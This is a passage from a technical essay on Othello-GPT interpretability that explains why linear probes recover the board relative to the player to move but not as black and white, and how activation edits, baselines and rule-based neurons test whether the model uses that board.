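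The attention heads give some reason to doubt that it always does. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* reports that most heads are "mine" or "yours" heads, and that their patterns hardly vary from game to game. A head with a fixed pattern selects moves by their distance from the current one, whoever made them. After a pass it would mix the two players' moves, and other parts of the model would have to correct the error. That would require detecting that a player had no legal move, which takes much information about the board. But an average over many games could easily hide changes in the few games with passes.

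A fairly simple direct test would be to train a linear probe on games without passes, as Nanda did, and then apply it to positions after a single pass. The two labellings disagree about every disc in those positions, so the probe could not score well under both. None of these studies includes this test.

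## Why can a linear probe read one labelling and not the other?

A linear probe reads the relative labels almost perfectly but can hardly tell black from white. Converting a relative label into an absolute one means multiplying it by a value that represents whose turn it is. A linear probe can't do this because it only computes a weighted sum of its inputs.

### Colour as a product

Let p be the turn bit, with p = +1 if Black is to move and p = −1 if White is. For one square, let r be the relative label, with r = +1 for mine, −1 for theirs and 0 for empty. Let c be the absolute label, with c = +1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty. Then

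c = p × r

The colour c equals r when Black is to move and −r when White is, so c = p × r. Since p × p is always 1, multiplying both sides by p gives r = p × c, so multiplying by p also converts absolute labels into relative ones.

The algebra is compatible with either scheme. A model could store p and c, in which case a linear probe would read black and white easily but fail on mine and theirs. Only an experiment can show which scheme a particular model uses.

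Suppose that Othello-GPT stores the turn and the relative label in separate directions. The residual stream vector is then

x = p·u + r·v + everything else

where u and v are fixed lists of 512 numbers, one for the turn and one for the square. Leaving aside "everything else" for the moment, any weighted sum of x, plus a constant, comes out as

s = ap + br + d

The probe's weights determine *a* and *b*, and *d* is the constant. To read *r*, the probe needs weights that set *a* to zero and make *b* large, and to read *p* it needs weights that set *b* to zero and make *a* large. No choice of weights produces *p* × *r*.

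Both features seem to be present. Linear probes read the relative label with up to 99.6% accuracy, and Baldwin's linear probes read the turn with more than 99% accuracy in a model of the same kind.

The model could compute whose turn it is from the move number. Models like Othello-GPT add a learned vector for each move's place in the sequence to the move's embedding. Nanda suggests looking for the turn direction by subtracting the average of these vectors over odd places from their average over even places. A direction found this way would track whether the move number is odd or even, so it would indicate the wrong player after a pass.

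Garg ran the original model on 1,000 random games. It predicted a legal move in 99.94% of positions overall and in 98.67% of positions after a pass, although nothing in the input marks the pass. In those positions, a model that went by the move number would choose a move for the player who had just passed. That player has no legal moves, so the model could be right only by luck. The later layers therefore probably use the true turn, which is also what p means here.

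### Why no line separates the four cases

An occupied square has four possible combinations of turn and relative label. The last column of the table gives the margin, which is the probe's score in favour of the correct colour: s if the disc is black and −s if it is white. The probe gets a case right when the margin is positive.

| To move | Relative label | p | r | c | Colour | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
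| Black | mine | +1 | +1 | +1 | black | a + b + d |
| Black | theirs | +1 | −1 | −1 | white | −a + b − d |
| White | mine | −1 | +1 | −1 | white | a − b − d |
| White | theirs | −1 | −1 | +1 | black | −a − b + d |

The four margins add up to zero whatever a, b and d are, so they cannot all be positive. Every linear probe that relies on p and r therefore gets at least one of the four cases wrong or leaves it undecided.

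A graph with p on one axis and r on the other shows the same thing. The four cases are the corners of a square, with the two black cases at opposite corners and the two white cases at the other two. Any straight line that puts both black corners on one side leaves at least one white corner on that side too.

This pattern is called exclusive-or (XOR): the disc is black when exactly one of the two statements "White is to move" and "this disc is mine" is true. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of course notes on neural networks, describes XOR as the simplest Boolean function that a single-layer perceptron, an early linear classifier, cannot compute. The chapter solves the problem by adding one hidden layer, which is also the difference between the linear and nonlinear probes of 2022.

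The argument so far assumes that the probe has only p and r, but a real probe takes all 512 numbers in the residual stream as input. If another direction tracked c, a linear probe could read black and white from it. The model could easily create such a direction. Its MLPs are nonlinear, so they could multiply the turn by the relative label for each square and write the product along a third direction.

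Linear probes with absolute labels failed at every layer, so Othello-GPT apparently does not also store black and white as linear directions. There is little reason for it to do so, because the rule for legal moves is simpler when discs are labelled relative to the player to move, and storing the board already takes up a lot of room. Nanda counts 64 directions for whose disc is on each square and 60 for whether a square is empty, which is about a quarter of the 512 dimensions. Directions for black and white could take up to 64 more, and they would add no information beyond the turn and the relative board.

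*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether the model keeps a second linear copy of the board. The researchers first trained a linear probe for each square on the residual stream after layer 5, using 50,000 games. The probes reached 99.4% accuracy on 10,000 other games, which suggests that the probes used relative labels. Differences between the three sets of weights in each probe define two directions. The researchers removed the activations' components along these directions and trained the probe again. Its accuracy fell to 33%, the same as random guessing among three categories.

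The paper concludes that the model's representation of the board is unique. The reported accuracy is a little puzzling, because a probe that always answered "empty" should score about 47% on ordinary positions. Perhaps the test gave the three categories equal weight. Either way, the result rules out a second linear copy of the relative board, but not a hidden copy of the absolute board. A linear probe trained on relative labels could not use an absolute copy, because it would have to multiply each square's colour by whose turn it is. The evidence against a linear absolute copy is still that the absolute probes failed.

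### What training does with an impossible target

A line that cannot get all four cases right can still get three of them. Take s = p + r − 1. The score is +1 when Black is to move and the disc is mine, which is correctly black. It is −1 in both white cases, which is also correct. Only the last case, a black disc that is "theirs" with White to move, comes out wrong, with a score of −3. If the four cases were equally common, this probe would name the colour correctly 75% of the time. (This has nothing to do with the 75% that real linear probes scored, which is a figure for the whole board, including empty squares.)

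Training does not find this line because researchers train these probes to minimise cross-entropy, not the number of mistakes. Cross-entropy is the same −log p penalty that was used to train the model, but here p is the probability the probe gives to the correct answer. For a choice between two colours, the penalty for a case with margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is small for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. The line above has margins of 1, 1, 1 and −3, so its average penalty is about 1.00. A probe that ignores its input and gives each colour a probability of one half has a lower average penalty of log 2, or about 0.69, so training favours that probe over the line.

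No other line does better. The penalty is a convex function of the margin (its graph curves upwards), so the average penalty over several cases is never lower than the penalty at their average margin. The four margins always average zero, where the penalty is log 2, so the average penalty is at least log 2. The best linear probe on equally common cases therefore has a, b and d all equal to zero, and it guesses colour no better than chance.

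Real games are not perfectly balanced, so it helps to ask what a linear probe can gain from the imbalance. Consider only occupied squares. Assume that each player is to move in half of the positions, so that the average of p is zero, and that the relative label is statistically independent of which player is to move. The covariance between two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together, and it determines the best linear prediction of one from the other. Writing E for an average,

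cov(c, r) = E[p r²] − E[p r] E[r] = 0

since each term contains E[p] as a factor, and

cov(c, p) = E[p² r] − E[p r] E[p] = E[r]

since p² = 1 and E[p] = 0.

So a linear probe cannot use the relative label to predict colour, even though the model stores that label almost perfectly. The probe can use only the turn bit, and its least-squares prediction is c ≈ E[r] × p. This prediction explains a fraction E[r]² of the variance in colour, which is small because E[r] is small.

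It is not quite zero, because the player about to move is usually a little behind. Suppose that player trails by D discs, places one disc and flips k. The difference between the players changes by 2k + 1, so the opponent now trails by 2k + 1 − D. Two successive deficits therefore add up to 2k + 1, and the average deficit is k + ½. In the opening, the first two moves flip one disc each. White trails by three discs after C5 and Black is level after C4, so the average deficit is one and a half.

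If a typical move flips two discs (a guess for illustration), the player to move trails by about two and a half discs on average. The average position has about 34 discs, so E[r] is about −0.07. The best use of the turn bit is then to guess that every disc belongs to the player who has just moved, which would be right about 54% of the time.

### Making the colour readable again

The multiplication isn't a problem if p never changes. A probe trained only on positions where Black is to move can read the colour along v, because c equals r in those positions. A probe trained only on positions where White is to move needs the direction −v, because c equals −r. This explains why Nanda's separate probes for odd and even moves both worked and had almost exactly opposite directions. When a single probe is trained on all the moves, half of the examples push it towards v and half towards −v, so their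 effects cancel.

Another way is to keep all the positions but multiply each activation vector by p before the probe sees it. Since p × p = 1 and p × r = c, this gives

p·x = u + c·v + p·(everything else)

The turn is now constant, so the colour lies along v, where a linear probe can read it. The probe can also identify empty squares, which sit in the middle at c = 0. If a three-way probe gives black a score of c, white a score of −c and empty a constant score of ½, the correct label always has the highest score.

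Relabelling the board multiplies the labels, rather than the activations, by p, and this is a stricter test of the model. If a researcher multiplies the activations by p, the probe needs the true turn for every new position it classifies. With relative labels, the researcher uses the turn only to prepare the answers for training and scoring, and the probe must produce "mine" or "theirs" from the activations alone.

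The third way is to give the probe a hidden layer. The colour can also be written as

c = |p + r| − 1

In the four occupied cases, p + r is 2, 0, 0 and −2. Taking the absolute value and subtracting 1 gives +1, −1, −1 and +1, which are the correct colours. For an empty square r is 0, so |p| − 1 = 0, which is also correct. An absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, since

|z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z)

A nonlinear probe therefore needs only two hidden units per square. One responds when Black is to move and the disc is mine, and the other when White is to move and the disc is theirs. The disc is black in both cases. (Li and colleagues' formula for their probe has no constant terms, but a probe without them could use |p| in place of 1, which would take two more units.) One unit would not be enough, because its output can only stay flat or change in one direction as p and r vary along a line, so the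 boundary between black and white would still be straight.

Nanda speculated that the 2022 probes extracted "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour" and combined the two with an XOR. He called the alternating labels "a pathological example for linear probes", because the direction a linear probe needs changes sign on every move.

This is still a conjecture, because the construction shows that a probe of the 2022 kind could recover the colours from a linear relative board, but not that the trained probes did so. Garg's measurements give it some indirect support. They cover linear and nonlinear probes for both sets of labels, trained on the same positions. Adding a hidden layer raised accuracy from 0.745 to 0.892 with absolute labels, but made no real difference with relative labels (0.986 for the linear probe and 0.985 for the nonlinear one). One would expect this if the hidden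 layer only has to multiply by the turn.

Li and colleagues found that their probes became more accurate as they added hidden units. This fits the explanation less well, since two units would be enough if p and r were perfectly clean. It may simply be because the stored features are noisy and overlap with other features, and because training often fails to find the smallest solution. But the same result would also be expected if the probes were combining several partial clues about each disc.

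Inspecting the trained probes would be a more direct test. If Nanda is right, the first layer of each probe should contain weights that respond to the turn and to the relative label of that square, in the combinations given above. Nanda considered taking apart one of the original nonlinear probes when he started his project, but it seemed like too much trouble, and he had less reason to do it after he found the linear representation.

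### Where the 75% comes from

Simple arithmetic about how a board fills up shows how much of the failed probes' 75% accuracy comes from recognising empty squares.

After t moves, 4 + t squares are occupied and 60 − t are empty. Averaged over positions from the first move to the 59th, 30 of the 64 squares are empty, or about 47%. Suppose a probe recognises every empty square and tosses a coin for the colour of every disc. It is right about all of the empty squares and half of the others:

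46.9% + ½ × 53.1% ≈ 73.4%

The assumption about empty squares is close to the truth, because the model has almost complete information about them after its first set of attention heads. The share of empty squares also fits the 52.95% error rate that Li and colleagues give in their text for always guessing "empty", rather than the 47% in their footnote.

Guessing colours by coin toss gives an accuracy a point or two below the 74.4% to 75.8% that Nanda and colleagues and Hazineh and colleagues found for absolute labels after the first layer. The small advantage from the turn bit could account for the difference. If the probe gets 54% of the colours right instead of 50%, its overall accuracy rises to about 75.4%. This agreement is only weak evidence, because it depends on a guess about how many discs a typical move flips, but the size of the effect is about right.

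The original 2022 probes' accuracy of 77% to 80% is harder to explain. It implies that they classified 56% to 62% of the colours correctly, which is probably more than the turn bit would allow. They may have used other information, such as which player first placed each disc. It is not clear why later replications found lower accuracy on what was supposed to be the same model.

The arithmetic also predicts how the accuracy of a failed probe should change during a game. With perfect knowledge of the empty squares and coin tosses for the rest, the share of correct answers after t moves is

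(62 − t/2) / 64

The probe's accuracy falls in a straight line, from 96% after the first move, when the board is almost empty, to 51% after the 59th, when the board is almost full and the probe does not do much better than a coin toss. A probe that could read the colours would not show this decline. The average of 75% hides it, so a plot of accuracy against move number would be much more informative.

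### How much can a predictor get without the model?

A coin toss is a low standard for colours, because a predictor can do better without looking inside the model or working out any flips. Garg measured how much better. He calls the score that a predictor reaches from a chosen set of simple inputs the floor, and the best score that the full input allows the ceiling. A probe score at or below the floor is no evidence that the activations contain anything beyond the simple inputs. The useful quantity is how much of the distance from floor to ceiling the probe covers:

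U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the list of moves determines the board. A U of 1 means the probe reads the board perfectly, 0 means it does no better than the simple inputs, and a negative value means it does worse.

The result depends on which inputs count as simple, so Garg used three sets, each including the one before it. The smallest contains only the move number and the position of the square. The next adds whether the square was among the last four moves, which player made that move, and how far the square is from the latest move. The largest adds whether anyone has played on the square, which player did, and how long ago, so it describes the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped.

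For each set, he trained several kinds of predictor, kept the one that did best on a separate selection of games, and tested it on unseen games. The probes used the same positions, eight from each of 1,000 games. The table gives accuracy for the floors and U for the probes.

| Simple inputs | Floor, absolute | U, linear probe | U, nonlinear probe | Floor, relative | U, linear probe | U, nonlinear probe |
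|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Also the last four moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A similar baseline that Nanda and colleagues measured independently supports the lowest baseline. They always chose the most common state of each square at each move, based on 60,000 games, and scored 61.8%. Their linear probe with absolute labels scored almost the same on the embedding, as one would expect before any layer has processed the input.

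With absolute labels, the linear probe scores 0.745, which is below the highest floor. The score is therefore not evidence of partial success, even though the probe seems to recover a third of the available information when compared with the lowest floor. With relative labels, the linear probe covers 92% of the distance from the highest floor to the ceiling. That floor leaves out only the effect of flips, so the probe must be reading a board on which the model has worked out nearly all of them.

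The comparison for absolute labels is a little unfair to the linear probe, because the 0.80 floor came from a gradient-boosted model, which adds up many small decision trees and can combine its inputs nonlinearly. When Garg repeated the comparison using only linear predictors, the floor fell to 0.762, which is still above the probe's score.

He also gave a linear predictor both the placement features and the model's activations, which should have raised accuracy if the activations contained any further linear information about black and white. With relative labels, accuracy rose from 0.808 to 0.989, but with absolute labels it went from 0.768 to 0.767, so the linear absolute probe had found nothing to add to the placement features. This combined test is stronger evidence than the comparison of separate scores, because a probe on the activations alone could score below the floor by missing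 some of what the placement features contain, even if it also picked up something new.

The XOR probably also affects the floors, which come from a predictor that never uses the model. The placement features record which player placed a disc relative to the player about to move, so converting them to black and white also requires multiplying by the turn. Restricting the predictor to linear combinations lowers the floor from 0.80 to 0.76 with absolute labels, but only from 0.81 to 0.80 with relative labels.

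The nonlinear probe's score of 0.45 with absolute labels seems to come mostly from too little training data, so it isn't good evidence that the model has worked out only half of the flips. Garg trained his probes on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than the earlier studies used, and describes their scores as lower bounds. His nonlinear probe reached 89% accuracy, while the best one in 2022 reached 98.3%. With a floor of 0.80, the same formula gives the 2022 probe a U of about 0.91, close to that of the linear probe with relative labels. The comparison is rough because the test games were different. A probe for absolute labels has to learn the multiplication separately for each square, which a probe for relative labels doesn't need to do.

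Garg points out that a rule of thumb that guessed some of the flips would score above the floor of 0.80 and lower every value of U. This could make only a limited difference for the relative probe, which is 98.6% accurate and so makes fewer than one error per board on average. To match it, a rule would have to get nearly every flip right, which would require most of the computation needed to replay the game.

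## Does the model use the relative board?

A linear probe can read the relative board from Othello-GPT almost perfectly, but it would score just as well even if no later layer used the board.

Cao and colleagues conclude that a model can play legally, and a probe can read the board from it accurately, while the model probably relies on memorised statistics. They cite work by Vafa and colleagues on a model trained on championship games, which accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of that model's moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. This example is not very clean, because Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes misread at least 9.4% of the squares in their own championship model. The model trained on random play did not have the same fault.

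A more direct test is to edit the model's activations so that the probe decodes a board B′, which differs from the true board B in one square, and then run the remaining layers. If those layers use the board state the probe decodes, the model should predict the moves that are legal on B′.

### Edits through the nonlinear probe

Li and colleagues made the first such edits in 2022, using their nonlinear probes and absolute labels. They changed the activations in small steps:

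x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the residual stream vector at the latest move, p(x) is the probe's reading, L is the cross-entropy penalty for a mismatch between that reading and B′, and α sets the size of the step. The step reduces this penalty by adjusting the activations while holding the probe's weights fixed, which is the reverse of training a probe.

Li and colleagues expected an edit at only one layer to fail because it would change only the vector at the latest move. The attention heads in the next layer would still copy in information from earlier moves, whose vectors reflect the old board. In one example, they changed the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, and the probe on the sixth layer read the original colour again. They therefore ran the model one layer at a time and repeated the edit after each layer. After a few repetitions, the later layers stopped changing the disc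 back. Editing after layers 4 to 8 gave the best results.

The same 512 numbers encode all 64 squares, so editing one square could disturb others. Li and colleagues tried penalizing changes to the other 63, but this did not clearly help.

They tested the method on 1,000 positions reachable by legal play and 1,000 unreachable ones. For a B′ with N legal moves, they took the model's N highest-rated moves and counted the illegal moves on that list plus the legal moves missing from it. Without an edit, the average error count was 2.68 for the reachable positions and 2.59 for the unreachable ones. With the edit, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06.

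The model's list and the list of legal moves both have N entries, so each illegal move on the model's list takes the place of a legal one and causes two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means about six illegal moves per 100 positions, so the list was entirely correct in at least 94% of them. The result for unreachable positions is more impressive, because the model cannot have memorised what follows a board that no game produces.

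Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of a chosen move changed. In the random-play model, the squares with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal. If a move captured discs along two lines, editing a square in one line had little effect, because the other line still made the move legal. We would expect this if the later layers apply something close to the rule for legal moves to the edited board.

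### Edits by adding one vector

Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated gradient steps with a single addition at each layer. In simplified notation,

x′ = x + αw

where w is the linear probe's direction for the desired label on one square. To turn a disc from "theirs" to "mine", they pushed the residual stream along the "mine" direction for that square. To erase a disc, they pushed it along the "empty" direction.

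The relative labels make it possible to flip a disc with a fixed vector. In the notation of the previous section, the activation vector contains a term r·v, where r is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". Turning "theirs" into "mine" means adding 2v, whoever is to move. Turning white into black would mean adding 2v on Black's turn and subtracting it on White's, so a fixed "black" vector would have the wrong sign on half of all turns.

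Nanda and colleagues used the same kind of test as Li and colleagues, with 1,000 cases, and added erasures, which the 2022 paper did not include. The table gives the average error counts.

| Edit | No edit | Gradient steps, nonlinear probe | Vector addition, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The two methods work equally well for colour changes. The gap between 0.12 and 0.10 comes to about ten misplaced moves in 1,000 cases, which could easily be chance. The gap for erasures, roughly 55 misplaced moves against 10, is probably real, but Li and colleagues developed their method for changing colours, so it may suit erasures less well.

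These results show that controlling the model doesn't require the hidden layer in the 2022 probes. Shifting the activations along the relative direction changes the predicted moves just as reliably, so the later layers must respond to that direction or to something else the shift changes. But the two methods could score equally while altering different features, and the model could have a further representation of the board that neither method touches. The edits show that the relative direction can influence the model's moves, but not that every prediction depends on it.

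Baldwin also reports that simple edits along linear probe directions worked almost perfectly, and that the model then chose moves that were legal on the edited board.

Nanda and colleagues ran a similar test on the directions for discs that had just flipped. They subtracted the "flipped" direction for one such disc, which should make the model choose moves as if the disc had kept its old colour. The average error count fell from 1.686 to 0.486. That is still far more errors than remain after editing the disc's label directly, perhaps because the model also gets information about the disc from other features.

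### Does any large push have the same effect?

Comparing probe directions with random ones is useful because moving a network's activations far enough in almost any direction could disrupt it. Disruption alone, however, would be unlikely to produce exactly the moves that are legal on a chosen board.

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) studied a 12-layer transformer trained on chess moves. They used a linear probe's weights to remove the piece that the model was about to move, then measured how much probability the model gave to moves that were legal without that piece. The average was 0.888 after the edit, compared with 0.41 for the unedited model. A random vector of the same length left the model's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the probe's vector, so the edit's direction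 mattered much more than its size.

They also found a large gap between reading a board and editing it. Some of their probes worked on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The best of these probes classified 88% of squares correctly, compared with 95% for the best ordinary linear probe. But edits based on the autoencoder barely improved on making no edit. (A linear probe on the chess model's embeddings already gets 78%, so 88% is a less impressive score than it seems.)

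The result also depends on the strength of the push. Davis and colleagues saw little or no effect with very small pushes, and the chess model produced nonsense with very large ones. *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2025) reports that the strength should fall exponentially as the input gets longer to keep the output valid. A failed edit may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong strength.

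### Why edits fail in the last layers

The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time in their own eight-layer model. They took a position with two possible next moves, gave the model one of them, and changed the activations to match the board that the other would have produced. If the model used the board at that layer, its scores for the following move should have moved toward those it gives after the other move. Averaged over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although linear probes are about 99.5% accurate there.

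Li and colleagues had seen the same thing with their own method. When they edited only the deepest layers, the probe read the new board but the model still predicted moves for the old one. They suggest that too few layers remained to compute new moves. The board in those layers may be left over from earlier computation. The residual stream keeps what each layer has added unless a later layer cancels it, so a probe can still read a board that the model has finished using.

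Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, located the change more precisely, in a newly trained model of the same size as Othello-GPT. They restricted attention so that, from a chosen layer onwards, each position could attend only to itself. Doing this from the seventh layer raised the model's loss by 0.013 nats (the unit of the −log p penalty), compared with a total loss of about 2.03. Starting from the sixth layer raised it by 0.076, and from the fifth or earlier by more than 0.258. By about the end of the fifth layer, then, the current vector contains nearly all the relevant information from earlier moves, and the last layers compute the next move from that vector alone.

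Their edits are consistent with this. They trained an inverse map, a small network that reverses a probe: it takes a relative board as input and produces a full activation vector. Overwriting the model's own vector with this output worked only after the fourth and fifth layers. Edits at earlier points failed because the following layers were still assembling a board from the moves, and edits at later points failed because the replacement vector lacked details that the model had since added.

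A single edit at the right depth was also enough. Brodjian and colleagues succeeded with one push along the linear probe's directions after the fourth layer. Li and colleagues had expected single-layer edits to fail, and Nanda and colleagues had found that they needed to edit several layers. The new result doesn't directly contradict the earlier work, because the studies used different methods and measures, and Brodjian and colleagues tried a wide range of strengths. But it suggests that the repeated edits partly made up for pushes that were too weak or in the wrong place.

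Hazineh and colleagues also tested very small models. A model with one layer and one attention head played legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes recovered the board from it about as well as from the first layer of deeper models. Edits had no effect on one-layer models, which Hazineh and colleagues take as evidence that these models don't use the board. But if the edit comes after the only layer, no MLP remains to apply the rules to the new board, so the edit would fail even if the model had used the board inside that layer. Their model with four layers and one head responded to edits much as the eight-layer model did, so a model does not have to be large to use the board.

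### Shortcuts late in the game

If the model always worked out its moves from the board, it should compute the whole board before the moves. To check this, Nanda and colleagues used linear probes to find the earliest layer at which all 64 squares were correct. They also applied the model's final output map to the intermediate layers to find the earliest one at which the predicted legal moves were all correct. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on.

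A move's legality depends on only a few squares, so requiring all 64 to be correct might be too strict. Nanda and colleagues repeated the test, first requiring only 90% of the board to be correct and then only the squares that made each legal move possible. The pattern was similar. They suggest that late in the game simpler features may be enough, such as whether an empty square lies on the edge or has the player's own discs around it. As the board fills up, an empty square also becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a rough guess is right more often.

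But the model still uses the board late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues edited positions after move 30, the average error count fell from 1.988 to 0.112, almost as low as in their main test. They offer two explanations: the model may contain several mechanisms for finding legal moves, or it may make a rough prediction in the early layers and correct it later using the board.

Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits became less effective late in the game, and suggest that the model may then rely only on "surface statistics". Nanda and colleagues' result makes it hard to accept that the model relies only on these. The two results could differ because of the number of layers edited. If part of the late-game prediction forms in the early layers, an edit at a single middle layer would come too late to change it, while an edit at every layer could also change the early features.

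### Changing the rules of the game

Edits work very well in standard Othello. Brodjian and colleagues tested whether they work wherever a probe can read the board by keeping the architecture and training the same and changing only the rules. In two of their three variants, a player can place a disc on any empty square next to one of their own discs, including diagonally. Only one of these two variants keeps flipping. The third variant keeps the normal placement rule but has no flipping.

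They made three kinds of edit: a push along the linear probe's directions, gradient steps through a nonlinear probe, and the inverse map. All three used relative labels. Each edit changed the colour of one disc after 20 moves. To score the result, they looked only at squares where the edit changed whether a move was legal, and compared the model's prediction with the correct predictions before and after the change:

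Edit Index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new)

Here d_old and d_new are the distances from the model's output to the predictions for the original and edited boards. The index is −1 if the output still matches the original board and +1 if it fully matches the edited one. A separate measure, Edit Fidelity, is the fraction by which the edit reduces the error over the whole output, so an edit that gets a few squares right but ruins the rest cannot count as a success. An edit counts as successful if its index is at least 0.4 and its fidelity is at least 0.25.

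The table also gives the linear probe's skill, which is 0 if it always guesses each square's most common state and 1 if it reads every square correctly. The first skill column is for a probe that is given only the list of moves, and the second is for a probe on the trained model.

| Rules | Skill, moves only | Skill, trained model | Edit Index, linear push | Edit Index, gradient steps | Edit Index, inverse map |
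|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flipping | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flipping | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

Probes read the board well under all four sets of rules, but all three edits succeed only in standard Othello. This makes the standard result more convincing, because it shows that the test can fail.

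In the two games without flipping, a disc keeps the colour of the player who placed it, so a linear probe can get the board from the list of moves alone. With standard placement, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern, so the square determines the disc's colour. A model trained on this game never needs to store colour separately from which squares are occupied, so the edit has no separate variable to change. The training data also contain nothing about what would happen if a disc had the other colour.

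Adjacent placement with flipping is the more worrying case, because the legal moves depend on the discs' colours, yet pushing along the probe's directions has only a weak effect. The probe does better on the trained model than on the list of moves, so the model computes something about the flips. Changing the activations with the inverse map succeeds, so the later layers can respond to a different board. In this game, then, the directions that are best for reading the board are not good enough for changing it. One possible reason is that moves flip only 0.27 discs on average, compared with 2.2 in standard Othello, so training puts less pressure on the model to keep an up-to-date board.

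The game with adjacent placement and no flipping shows that whether an edit fails can also depend on how it is tested. Without flips, the number of moves fixes how many discs each player has, so no legal game can produce a board with one disc changed. When Brodjian and colleagues changed two discs of opposite colours, which gives a board that a legal game can reach, the inverse map succeeded with an index of +0.88, but the two probe-based edits still failed.

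The inverse map also succeeded on single discs in this game when trained only on positions after exactly 20 moves. It worked after 18 and 22 moves but failed after 19 and 21, when the other player was to move. The same relative board must therefore produce quite different activations depending on whose turn it is, so relative labels describe this model's internal state less neatly than they do in standard Othello. The inverse map trained on all moves also failed with absolute labels.

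Brodjian and colleagues suggest that a model stores only the information about past moves that prediction requires. In standard Othello, flipping makes it hard to find a simpler summary of those moves than the board itself, while simpler rules allow one. This plausibly explains the pattern, but the evidence comes from only four games, which differ in difficulty as well as in what the model must store. The edits test only the next prediction after move 20, so they provide no evidence about the late-game shortcuts.

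### A board, or many local rules?

On a rival account, Othello-GPT has learned many rules about particular squares instead of a general procedure for playing the game. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes an example from earlier work, a neuron in the second layer. If A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

This rule is often right, because a disc on A4 may have captured those on B4 and C4. But A4 could have been a legal move because of a different line. If the discs on B4 and C4 belong to the player now about to move and D4 is empty, nothing flips on the line from A4 to D4, and the rule is wrong about all three squares. Other parts of the model would have to correct it.

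To look for such rules systematically, the 2025 researchers tried to predict each neuron's activation with a small decision tree, which asks at most four yes-or-no questions. The trees could use the relative state of each square, the last move, and which discs had just flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect patterns that make a move legal. One such pattern, which first suggested the relative labels to Nanda, is that C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine.

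The researchers then checked whether the rules described what the neurons do. When they replaced the neurons' activations with the trees' predictions, the model still chose legal moves with high accuracy. It did much worse when they replaced the activations with their averages or removed them. In a narrower test, they switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a given move legal. Outside the central 4×4 area, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, and in 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect is specific to the pattern, but the move kept much of its probability in most positions, so other neurons must also support it.

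The model can store a linear relative board and still use local rules to calculate. Many of the rules take the relative board as input, and the rule for A4 writes its result back to the board. The researchers also trained trees on the board that linear probes read from the model, and these performed about as well as trees trained on the true board.

A linear board makes local rules easy to build. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and responds strongly only if the sum is high enough. Suppose the three conditions "C0 is empty", "D1 is theirs" and "E2 is mine" each add 1 to the sum when true and 0 when false. A neuron with a threshold of 2.5 then responds only when all three hold. If the directions encoded black and white instead, the same neuron would have to respond to opposite colours on alternate turns, which a single sum and threshold cannot do.

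The local rules conflict with the stronger claim that the model has learned the rules of Othello in the compact form a person would write. A short program applies one capture rule to every square and direction, while Othello-GPT seems to have separate neurons for many particular cases. The edits cannot show which method the model uses, because both would produce the right moves from an edited board.

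It is also unclear how much of the model the local rules explain. More than half of the neurons in the sixth layer did not fit a small tree well, either because they follow longer rules or because they do something else. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* points to circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not work by local rules.

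## Does the linear result show that the nonlinear reading was wrong?

The linear result shows that the nonlinear reading was partly wrong. The 2022 finding that linear probes cannot distinguish black discs from white still holds. When Garg repeated the test in 2026, the linear probe did worse than a guess based on who had placed each disc. But the broader conclusion that the model has no linear code for the board was false. Linear probes recover the board almost perfectly when discs are labelled as the current player's or the opponent's, and editing the model's activations along the probes' directions changes its moves as expected. One small game-playing model cannot, however, establish that neural networks in general use linear codes.

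Nanda and colleagues similarly write that their results "do not contradict" the earlier ones, and they describe the linear board as closely related to the nonlinear one. They are right about the measurements, but a little generous to the 2022 paper's conclusion that the representation of the board is essentially nonlinear. The nonlinearity disappears once the labels take account of whose turn it is.

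One could still say that Othello-GPT represents black and white nonlinearly, since a nonlinear probe can recover them from the turn and the relative board. Whether this counts as representing them depends on whether the model ever uses black and white rather than "mine" and "theirs", and editing its activations can't settle that. When Black is to move, turning a white disc black is the same change as turning "theirs" into "mine". The rules also treat the two colours alike, so a model that converted the board to black and white before choosing a move would choose the same moves as one that didn't. The best evidence against such a conversion is that the neurons researchers have been able to interpret mostly respond to "mine" and "theirs".

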